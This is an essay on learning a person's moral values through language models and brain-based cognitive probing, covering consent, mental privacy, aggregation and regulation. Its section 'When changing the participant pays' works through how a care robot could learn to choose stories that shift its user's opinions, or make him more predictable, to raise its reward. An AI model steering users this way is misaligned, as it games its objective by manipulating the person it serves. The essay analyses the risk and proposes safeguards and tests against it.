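Language models can already predict many moral verdicts without brain recordings, so a system that uses such recordings has to predict verdicts better. The best-known model built to predict moral verdicts is Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly made by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels for 92.8 percent of situations outside its training data, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4. Its verdicts also changed with context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

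Newer general-purpose models predict average moral ratings well without special training. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked 727 Americans to rate the morality of acts in 144 short scenarios, half of them newly written. GPT-5's ratings correlated at 0.97 with the average human ratings.

A high correlation shows that a model puts the acts in nearly the right order, but its ratings may still be too high or too low. GPT-5's typical error was about one point on a scale from −4 to 4, while the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by 0.23 points. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the same problem in two older models. The models' ratings correlated highly with those of 940 people but clearly differed from the people's ratings in 52 of 60 situations.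 The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

Critics also doubt that the models respond to what a scenario means. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. People gave an average rating of 2.60 to someone who campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully", their rating fell to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. Across four models, correlations with human ratings were 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios and 0.46 to 0.64 for the reworded ones.

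Dillion and her co-authors replied that some of the new sentences made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing and disagreed more about them. After allowing for both, the team no longer found a significant difference in the models' errors between the original and reworded versions. But with only 30 pairs, their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a substantial difference, and the sentence about rightfully convicted prisoners is easy to understand. Dillion and her co-authors' own rewordings were clearer, and the models' ratings of these correlated with human ratings at 0.89 to 0.95.

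The dispute matters for the learning loop because a model insensitive to small changes in wording could not predict whether the man would respond differently to a phone call from a robot than to one from a neighbour. Biases could also distort a model's predictions. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". Either bias could matter for a care robot, which often has to decide whether to step in at all.

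### Predicting one person

These results are mostly about averages, and individuals are much harder to predict. Dillion and her co-authors gave the language model Llama 3.3 seven facts, including age, religion and education, about each of 16,000 people in 32 countries, and asked it to answer a survey on family values as each person would. The correlation between its answers and people's real answers was only 0.28.

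A model's predictions can correlate highly with a person's answers even if the model has learned nothing about that person. For example, a model that predicts that everyone considers murder worse than lying, and lying worse than being late, will correlate well with almost anyone's answers. A stricter test is to check, one question at a time, whether the model can predict which people will agree more strongly than others. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) applies this test to "digital twins", language models supplied with detailed information about a real person. The extra information helped, but the correlation was still modest, about as strong as that between height and intelligence. The survey questions were general rather than specifically moral.

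Training on a person's own moral judgements also helps. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) describes a model with an added component that learns the habits of each person who labelled its training texts. This model predicted individual labels better than one without the component, so at least some of the disagreement between people was learnable. The gain can be small, though, as it was for the personal models that Deng and colleagues trained on people's answers to everyday dilemmas.

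Brain responses would therefore be most useful for predicting where one person departs from the average, but a weak decoder would rarely change a prediction. Suppose a language model given only the story's text puts the probability that the man will object at 80 percent, and a decoder that is right 66 percent of the time then predicts that he won't. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to 67 percent, so he is still more likely to object than not. The probability would fall below half only after three such decoder predictions in a row, assuming their errors were independent.

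Language models might help more with choosing scenarios. GPT-5's estimates of how widely people's ratings of each scenario would vary had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual variation. This is far better than the result from Deng and colleagues' group model, although the two studies measured different things. However, GPT-5's confidence in its own ratings did not indicate how accurate they were. The newest model in these comparisons dates from August 2025, so current models may do better.

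### The same verdict for different reasons

Two people, or a person and a model, can give the same verdict for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who finds out that a colleague is billing a health insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. People and five language models rated the doctor's moral character and motives.

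The models largely agreed with people about character, rating the doctor more highly for reporting the fraud than for keeping quiet, but they disagreed about motives. People did not think a doctor who reported the fraud cared more about helping others, but they did see more hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the reporting doctor as more motivated to help, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and none showed as large an increase in hostility ratings as people did. Comparing only the character ratings would have missed this difference. However, Wu and Dreher tested only one story, and motive ratings don't directly show how people or models reached their verdicts.

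Researchers can look for such differences by asking for reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators and language models chose from a list the moral considerations behind each verdict, so the researchers could compare verdicts and reasons separately. This is a better test than comparing verdicts alone, but a reason picked from a list may not be what produced the verdict.

### Two value models that fit every answer

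Collecting more answers from a person will not necessarily reveal their values, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018). People make mistakes, so a system that learns values from behaviour has to decide which behaviour expresses a value and which is an error, and the behaviour alone does not show which is which.

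Suppose a man judges four phone calls to a relative. The caller is either a neighbour or a robot, and the call is either useful or useless. The system has two possible accounts of his answers. Under "people, not machines", he values useful calls at +1 and calls by a robot at −2, and his answers contain no systematic error. Under "only help matters", he values useful calls at +1 and doesn't care who makes them, but a prejudice against machines that isn't part of his values lowers his response to a robot by 2. The standard logistic function converts each total into the probability that he will approve.

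| Phone call | People, not machines | Only help matters | Probability that he approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, useful | value 1 | value 1 | 73% |
| Neighbour, useless | value 0 | value 0 | 50% |
| Robot, useful | value −1 | value 1, prejudice −2 | 27% |
| Robot, useless | value −2 | value 0, prejudice −2 | 12% |

The two accounts give the same probability for every call, so showing him more of these scenarios cannot show which is true. Reading his responses perfectly would not help, because each response already combines value and prejudice. The difference doesn't matter if the robot only has to predict what he will say. But if it has to act on his values, it should never make the useful call under the first account and should make it under the second.

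Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour, including mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour, so even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation could not rule out any set of wants.

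Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't solve the problem by choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, because some absurd accounts of a person's behaviour are extremely simple. In one, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. In another, he wants nothing and just follows his habits. In a third, he wants the opposite of everything he does and is perfectly bad at getting it. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour. The account that most people would find sensible, in which he has some values and makes some mistakes, is probably more complicated, because it also has to separate the actions that reflect his values from the mistakes.

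Despite this result, people regularly infer each other's values, because they make assumptions, for example that someone who regrets a choice probably made a mistake. A designer can build in similar assumptions. The kidney studies already did so by using a choice model in which people err at random, mostly when they value the options almost equally. If that assumption is correct, enough varied answers will reveal the weights, but the model will record a participant's consistent prejudice as a value.

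The proof concerns behaviour, whereas electrodes record some of what happens between the want and the answer, so brain recording might distinguish distaste for machines from concern for privacy. Someone would still have to decide which signal belongs to his values and which to his mistakes, because the recording would not show which is which. If he disowned his dislike of machines when asked, treating that remark as more authoritative than his earlier reactions would also be an assumption, though many people would accept it.

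### Values that form while a person answers

So far, the argument has assumed that the man has definite values before anyone asks about them. Psychologists who study choice have found that people often work out a preference only when asked, and that the form of the question affects which preference they reach.

In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic asked participants to consider two road-safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million, while the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds of those asked to choose picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same programmes with one cost missing, and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Nearly all of them gave figures that implied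 the cheaper programme was better.

Choosing between the programmes draws people's attention to the more important consideration, lives, while filling in a price makes them work out an exchange rate between lives and money. A system that asked people to choose would conclude that most were willing to pay the extra $43 million to save 70 more lives, and one that asked them to fill in a price would conclude that hardly anyone was. Both sets of answers might be sincere, so reading them perfectly would not show which set to store.

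In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic uses such results to argue that people often build their preferences while answering. The economist Charles Plott instead proposed the "discovered preference hypothesis", that people have underlying preferences and find out what they are through practice and feedback. The two views probably fit different cases. Most people already know whether they oppose torturing children, but someone who has just heard of robots that telephone relatives may have no view about them until asked. Answers in the kidney studies were unstable, which suggests that forming a view might take several attempts.

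A value model can still be useful if he forms his view while answering, since he may form it carefully from long-held beliefs about privacy and family. But designers should then describe the model as a record of the view he reached when asked certain questions. They should also ask in more than one way, because a trade-off that appears only when he fills in numbers is a poor basis for decisions about his care.

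### Reasons that change direction

A list of weights also assumes that a consideration always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists deny this. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of the view, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a reason for an action in one case may be no reason at all in another, or may be a reason against it. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure in his work makes the torture worse.

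The phone call could work like this too. Normally, the fact that the son would be glad to get the call counts in its favour. But if he is glad because it gives him another excuse to run his father's life, his gladness may count against it. A designer can add a term for this exception, but according to particularists, no finite list of terms will cover every exception.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They argued that people learn to use words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, so people must have picked up a pattern, which a principle could in theory describe. A particularist can answer that people also learn to recognise faces without being able to state a rule for it.

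If either side is right about how people learn, a machine might also learn moral judgement from examples. Particularism is mainly a problem for models with a few fixed weights. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, as Delphi's changing verdicts on killing a bear suggest. But a neural network usually needs far more examples than one person can provide. It could learn common patterns from other people's judgements and then adjust to the man's answers. The adjustment would be least reliable for the unusual combinations of features that particularists consider most important.

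### Values that preferences leave out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences are the right thing to learn. A preference ranks one option above another but does not include the reason. A man may prefer washing alone to having help because he cares about his dignity, because he is shy, or because the helper has cold hands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a ranking leaves out the richer meaning of values such as dignity.

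They also argue that people cannot always rank their options. Suppose the man cannot decide between moving to a safe nursing home and staying in his own flat. In the choice model, this is a tie, with a 50 percent probability for each option. If it were a tie, a small improvement to one option, such as a slightly nicer room in the home, should settle the matter. If he still can't decide, he does not value the two options equally, and he may have no common scale for comparing them. A system could test this by offering the improvement, but it would need repeated answers to distinguish real indecision from noise.

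Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role instead of preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A care robot would act as a good carer should, by standards that patients, families, nurses and others had negotiated. These standards would settle some questions that studying the user could not. For example, the user might prefer the robot to tell the nurse that he has taken his pills when he hasn't, but a good carer wouldn't lie about it.

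Those who favour learning preferences can reply that a model can include dignity if its scenarios describe it, and can represent indecision by keeping several sets of weights and recommending an option only when all of them favour it. Under the proposal, negotiators would still need to find out what people think, and answers to scenarios could be one source. Shared standards may also override a person's unusual convictions, which are the reason for building a personal value model. A sensible compromise would be to set limits according to the role and follow the person's own values within them, but designers would still have to work out how wide those limits should be.

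### What a person approves and what is right

Even a complete model of a person's values would not necessarily be a correct model of right and wrong. A person's approval of something is a fact about their psychology, and concluding that the thing is right requires a further premise connecting approval with rightness. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume's remarks on "is" and "ought".

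Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi with about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of all the statements, but with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by social class or wealth. When the wording changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", overall disagreement fell to 0.2 percent, so the system had probably learned facts about how the world treats people as well as opinions about how it ought to. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* criticizes Delphi for a similar slant towards the rich. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful.

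Jiang and her co-authors counted the disagreements about rights as errors because they assumed that everyone has all the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They did not get this assumption from Delphi's accuracy at predicting labels. If the crowdworkers had shared the prejudice, a system that reproduced it would have scored higher. The researchers describe Delphi as a model of what people judge, not of moral truth, and they added one version with extra training data about social justice and another with explicit moral rules. They also connect the project with Rawls's 1951 decision procedure, but his conditions for a considered judgement are much stricter than any that an ordinary crowdworker's label has to meet.

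How much evidence a learned value model provides about what is right depends on one's view of what morality is. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the model records one person's moral beliefs, and decoding those beliefs more accurately does not make them more likely to be true. Realists who treat intuitions as evidence would give the model some weight, particularly where many people reach the same view independently. Shared prejudice can also produce agreement, so they would still compare the model with arguments and principles, as in reflective equilibrium.

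Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to some standard. If that standard is the person's own, the model comes close to describing what is right for him, although he may misapply the standard, for example by getting a fact wrong. If the standard is his society's, his answers are only a small sample of it, and a model like Delphi would describe it better. But then Huckleberry Finn's neighbours were correct, relative to their society's standard, that he should have turned Jim in, which many people take as a reason to reject the theory.

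Ideal-observer theories resemble the learning loop most closely, because they define rightness by reactions. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, Roderick Firth (1952) proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would react to it with approval. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine everyone's experience vividly, has no personal stake or particular attachments, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. On this view, a system would have to learn how the man would react if he had these traits.

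Scenarios could bring the man slightly closer to ideal conditions by giving him the facts, letting him see the phone call from the son's side, and replacing his own son with a stranger's. But the system could observe only his reactions as he is. To predict how he would react under ideal conditions, it would have to extrapolate well beyond its data, and no observation could check the result. In a 1955 reply to Firth, Richard Brandt raised the further problem that two ideal observers might react differently. If they did, the theory would either give no answer or become a kind of relativism.

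A designer may avoid all this by promising only that the robot will act on its user's values, as a good assistant would. This is reasonable when the decision concerns the user's own breakfast or privacy, but less convincing when he wants the robot to spy on the nurse, since his approval doesn't make the spying acceptable to her.

### From one person to many

One way to include other people is to learn a value model for each of them and combine the models' predictions by voting. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using about 18 million choices by 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine. They estimated each user's weights from that person's choices, then averaged the weights into a single summary model. For a new self-driving car dilemma, the summary model predicts how the users would rank the options, and a voting rule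 uses those rankings to choose one. The researchers proved that, for models of this kind, every voting rule that satisfies a fairly mild condition chooses the same option.

The method has the practical advantage that people don't have to vote at the moment the car must decide. But each user made only about 14 choices on average, which is very little data for estimating so many weights. Averaging the models of 1.3 million people may partly cancel their individual errors, but averaging over a household or a hospital ward would not.

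Averaging weights can also give a different result from counting votes. Suppose three residents share a care robot, and their value models score an unrequested phone call at −1, −1 and +5. They would vote two to one against the call, but the average score is +1, which favours it. The third resident may care more about the call, but in the choice model a large weight may only mean that a person answers consistently, so one resident could outweigh the other two just by answering more consistently.

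Even voting can leave it unclear what the group has decided. Suppose the residents agree that the robot may telephone only if there is an emergency and emergencies override privacy. The first resident accepts both conditions, the second accepts only that there is an emergency, and the third accepts only that emergencies override privacy. Each condition has majority support, yet two of the three residents reject the call. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this is a general problem for groups that vote on connected questions. Designers must therefore decide whether the models should vote on verdicts or on the reasons behind them, and the choice may change what the robot does.

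Yampolskiy's separate simulated universes would remove the need to combine people's values, but they suit tastes better than moral opinions. A man who likes quiet has no reason to mind if his neighbour's universe is noisy. But if he believes that cruelty is wrong, he believes it is wrong in his neighbour's universe too, at least if anyone there can suffer. Giving him a universe without cruelty would spare him from living among it, but would not address his objection to cruelty in other universes.

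This feature of moral opinions also causes trouble for voting, because a vote on a moral question is usually a vote on how to treat other people. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own life, from external preferences, which are about what others should get. He argued that counting external preferences can deny people equal treatment. If most residents of a ward think a certain patient deserves less attention, their votes would give the robot a reason to neglect her, even if it had learned their values accurately.

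Some of those affected will have no value model. The nurse may never have seen a scenario, and small children and animals cannot answer one. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists three decisions designers must make before they can combine people's views: whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers cannot settle the first by a vote, because they would already need to know who could vote.

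## Consent, mental privacy and the effect of probing on the participant

A person filling in a questionnaire about immigration knows that somebody wants his opinion, and he can lie, skip the question or stop. Cognitive probing can take these options away, because he may not realize he is being asked a question and the answer comes from his brain activity.

Krol and Zander (2019), in *Cognitive and Affective Probing for Neuroergonomics*, count anything a computer does as a possible probe, including a sound, a message or a reply to the user's input. Some probes are obvious, such as the odd tones that researchers play during a task to measure mental workload. Others are less noticeable. For example, a computer could measure how the brain responds to notifications that would have appeared anyway, learn which ones raise the user's workload, and hold those back when the user is busy. Similarly,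 an assistant that summarises the morning's news could probe the reader's moral values by adding a story about a deportation and recording the next second of EEG, without the reader noticing the probe.

Participants who know they are being recorded can spoil the recording by clenching their jaw or taking off the electrodes. But they can't easily withhold one reaction while sharing the rest, as they could by leaving a question blank on a questionnaire. According to DFG's project report, people cannot choose when to feel an emotion or prevent a computer from detecting it, which overstates what decoders can do.

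Krol, Haselager and Zander, who defined cognitive probing, name three things that it threatens: informed consent, privacy of thought and the assignment of responsibility.

### Agreeing to questions that nobody has written yet

Haider, in *Grey Matter's Grey Areas*, a student dissertation on brain-computer interfaces and privacy, asks how people can consent to the collection of data they cannot control. Thoughts are often impulsive, so nobody can predict what a device will pick up. This doesn't by itself rule out consent, since patients consent to blood tests without controlling or predicting the results. But a patient can find out beforehand which tests the laboratory will run. In a learning loop, each scenario depends on the earlier responses, so when the participant signs the consent form, even the designer doesn't know which scenarios the system will show.

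The man with the care robot might agree to stories about phone calls and cameras. A month later, the system might still be testing whether he distrusts machines or dislikes intrusion, and show him a story about a dying woman whose husband keeps the nurses out of the room. If his own wife died in hospital, he would be unlikely to think his consent covered that story.

In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) discuss a related worry about devices for treating neurological and psychiatric disorders. When artificial intelligence runs such a device, it may interfere with the user's mind in unforeseen ways, and without consent this might infringe the user's mental rights. A moral-probing system could reduce the problem by asking for consent before each new topic.

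### An employer and immigration

Haider imagines an accountant called Jacob, whose employer makes him wear a headset that trains his attention. His boss uses the headset's recordings to tell him off for drinking on Sunday night. While he is being told off, Jacob thinks about how much he dislikes his job, then wonders whether his boss will find that out too.

Suppose Jacob's employer also wants to know what the staff think about immigration. The office software slips short comments about it into their daily news summary, and the headset records how each person responds. Jacob has never discussed immigration at work, and he may have kept quiet because he knows his boss's opinion. Brain reading in a case like this could affect what *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* (Mecacci and Haselager, 2017) calls "the private character of mind".

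An inaccurate decoder would not protect him. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees hold the view the employer is looking for, and the decoder is right 66 percent of the time, much better than Gherman and Zander managed for moral agreement. It would correctly flag 66 of the 100 and wrongly flag 306 of the other 900. About 82 percent of the people flagged would not hold the view, and none of them could defend themselves by pointing to what they had said.

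The employer could also take more readings. It takes 24 readings for the majority to be 95 percent reliable, which is a lot to ask of a willing participant, but an employee who reads from a screen all day might supply them in a week without noticing. Even then, about a third of the people flagged would not hold the opinion.

Krol and Zander argue that employees must control all access to their individual responses and to the models built from them. They want regulation against unauthorised access in place before anyone uses probes at work. They also note that managers decide which hardware and software their staff must use, which seems to weaken employees' control over access. An employee who is formally free to withhold his profile may worry about what his refusal will suggest.

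Merely suspecting hidden probes could harm people. Haider compares brain-reading devices to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate without the inmates knowing when. Bentham expected inmates to behave as if they were always watched. Employees who suspected probes might likewise avoid certain news or try to steer their own thoughts, and the system's records would then reflect their caution as well as their opinions.

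### Disavowing a reaction

Responsibility is fairly clear when someone controls a device on purpose. Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu argue in *When Thinking is Doing* that people should mostly treat actions performed through a brain-computer interface as ordinary actions. They also argue that the law, which defines action as willed bodily movement, should broaden its definition to include them. If a man steers his wheelchair by imagining hand movements and carelessly runs over someone's foot, he is to blame.

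A person using a passive interface does not deliberately give it any commands. Suppose a care robot interprets a man's response to a story as approval of unrequested phone calls. The next day it phones his son, who cancels a holiday to come home. The man says he never wanted the call.

He might mean that the decoder misread him, in which case the reading should be discarded and the manufacturer bears some responsibility. Or he might admit that he felt a moment of relief at the thought of his son coming, but deny that this was his opinion. Then the decoder may have worked perfectly, and the designer is at fault for letting a feeling count as an instruction. He might also have held the opinion at the time and changed his mind since, but he never told the robot to do anything.

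It may be hard to tell which of these is true. The man cannot inspect his own brain signal, and his memory of the story may have changed once he saw what the call led to. He could also make the opposite mistake and accept the call as his own decision because the robot told him that his brain had approved, although he would have said no if asked.

Deleting a disavowed reading is easy in a simple value model. If the reading multiplied the odds of a hypothesis by 1.7, dividing them by 1.7 undoes the change, as long as the system kept a record of the reading. A neural network trained on the reading has no equivalent step, and its developers may have to retrain it without that reading. Neither method can restore the son's lost holiday, so a robot should probably never act towards other people on an implicit response alone. If it asks first and the man says yes, he has made the decision himself.

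### Comments by strangers who did not exist

Even a careful experiment may hide the purpose of its material from participants. For their 2025 study, Gherman and Zander wrote all the moral statements themselves but told participants that strangers had left them as comments on YouTube, because earlier work suggested that people react more strongly to a moral statement when somebody appears to hold it. Half the comments were meant to offend the egalitarian participants. One called for imprisoning Iranian women who do not cover their heads. Gherman and Zander told participants the truth at the end.

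The university's ethics committee approved the study, and participants gave written consent. They knew that the researchers were recording their brain activity, and they pressed a button after every statement, so the researchers deceived them only about who had written the comments. This seems a small harm when the experiment ends the same day with an explanation. A system that hid its probes in everyday life would offer no natural moment for one. Its users might go on believing that dozens of real strangers had written the offensive comments, and think worse of their neighbours as a result.

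The material seemed to upset participants only slightly. The increase in how distressed they felt had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the task had no effect. The p-value for the increase in feeling upset was 0.09. Both tests were for an increase only, which is a lenient standard. The weak result was disappointing because the experiment needed strong reactions, but it is somewhat reassuring about the participants' welfare.

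This result shouldn't be very reassuring, because the comparison included only 12 people, too few to rule out a sizeable increase. The study also had no comparison group, and the session lasted about three and a half hours, so tiredness could explain part of the change. The researchers do not report repeating their selection questionnaires afterwards, so it is unclear whether the 80 hostile comments changed anyone's opinions. Participants might have become more firmly egalitarian in reaction to the comments, or more used to hearing such things.

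### When changing the participant pays

If scenarios can change a person's opinions, a system may learn to choose scenarios that change them in ways that increase its reward. Suppose the care robot receives +1 each time its user shows approval and −1 each time he shows objection. He approves 80 percent of the time when the robot asks before phoning his son, which gives an average reward of 0.6. When it phones without asking, he approves only 30 percent of the time, which gives an average of −0.4. At this stage, the robot earns more reward by asking.

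But the robot also chooses which stories he reads. Suppose that 50 stories about old people saved by an unrequested call would raise his approval of such calls to 95 percent, for an average reward of 0.9. While he is reading them, the average reward is only 0.2. Asking first earns an average of 0.6, so the robot loses 50 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 20 points, during the stories. Afterwards it earns 0.3 points more per call than it would by asking first, and it makes up the loss after 67 calls. A system that considers only the next response would keep asking, while one that adds up its rewards over several hundred calls would do better by changing his mind. The robot could learn to do this without being programmed to persuade, if it tried such stories by chance and connected them with the higher rewards that followed.

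Rewarding the system for learning, as active learning does, removes the direct incentive to win approval. But if the designer measures learning by how accurately the system predicts later answers, the system can also improve its score by making the participant more predictable. The kidney studies suggest how this might happen. Participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, even though the researchers' software was not rewarded for causing this. If blunt, one-sided stories led to simpler answers, a system scored on prediction would be rewarded for showing more of them.

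Brain signals add a further risk. In Van Berkum's experiment, the differences in brain response were larger for strong opinions than for mild ones, so a system that selects scenarios for clear signals might choose increasingly upsetting ones. If each scenario left the participant more agitated and his next response stronger, the system would become even more likely to continue. Krol and Zander call for safeguards against feedback loops that lead to extreme emotions. One such safeguard would be for a person, rather than the learning system, to set a limit on how upsetting the scenarios may be.

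Designers could test for these effects by randomly assigning users to see either scenarios chosen by the system or scenarios drawn at random from the same collection. Everyone would answer a separate set of questions beforehand and again some months later, and the designers would withhold those answers from the system. If opinions moved further in the first group, and in the direction that raised the reward, the system would probably be changing its users. Some change in both groups would be harmless or even welcome, since people often improve their views by thinking through cases. Change is worrying when it occurs because it raises the system's reward.

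### Rules on neural data

In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that national policies can build on. Its principles include freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their mind and body. Smedley (2025) reports that it also warns against workplace uses that monitor productivity or profile employees, and stresses explicit consent. Jacob's employer would go against this advice, but the recommendation carries no penalty.

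Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Gherman and Zander cite this provision when they say it is unclear how brain-based detection of mental states could safely comply with the rules. The provision would seem to cover a system that detected an employee's disgust at a comment. If the system detected only disagreement, the employer might argue that disagreement is an opinion and not an emotion.

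That argument could conflict with Article 5(1)(g), which prohibits sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer such things as their political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The Act's definition of biometric data includes data on physiological characteristics, so it may well include EEG. This second prohibition is not limited to workplaces and makes no exception for consent. Depending on how courts interpret it, it might also cover a care robot that classified a willing user by his philosophical beliefs.

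Other laws protect the data itself. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer privacy laws. Colorado's definition applied only to data used or intended for identifying people, and a value model does not need to identify anyone. California's excluded anything inferred from non-neural information, so a value model learned from button presses would not count as neural data, even if it described the same values as one learned from brain activity. UNESCO's brochure on the recommendation is broader, mentioning "other data that may be used to infer mental states" alongside neural data.

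Data laws also don't address influence well. A company could obtain consent for every recording, store it securely and delete it on request, and its system could still choose stories that make users easier to please. The AI Act prohibits some manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so it might not cover a slow change in a user's opinion of something like phone calls.

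### Probing that the participant can see

Probing is not necessarily wrong. Krol and Zander point out that adults choose to watch horror films, so people may reasonably agree to let a machine stir up unpleasant emotions. They imagine a book that detects which character a reader likes best and rewrites later passages to affect the reader's experience. Someone who bought the book for that purpose would have little reason to complain. They also insist on full disclosure, informed consent and the user's ownership of the data.

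For the man with the care robot, visible probing could mean that he starts each session and sees what the system concluded from each response. He could correct a conclusion before it enters the value model, and stop without losing any of the robot's help. Under these conditions, the loop might be less intrusive than a robot that quietly infers his values from months of watching him at home, and it might also tell him something he wanted to know about himself.

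Telling someone that a story is a test may change how they react to it. Medical trials partly solve this problem by having patients agree in advance not to learn until later whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. The man could similarly agree that, for the next two weeks, some of the stories in his morning news would be inventions about care and privacy. The researchers would not tell him which ones until the end, when they would go through them with him. This would hardly work for Jacob, who needs his job and may not feel free to refuse.

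People who can neither speak nor press a button may have the most to gain. A reliable decoder of moral agreement, if anyone built one, might be their only way to have a say in their own care. But they might also be unable to consent, or to object when the system misjudged their values. Someone who expects to lose the ability to communicate could consent beforehand, name a person to supervise the system, and record enough explicit answers for that person to notice if the value model began to drift.
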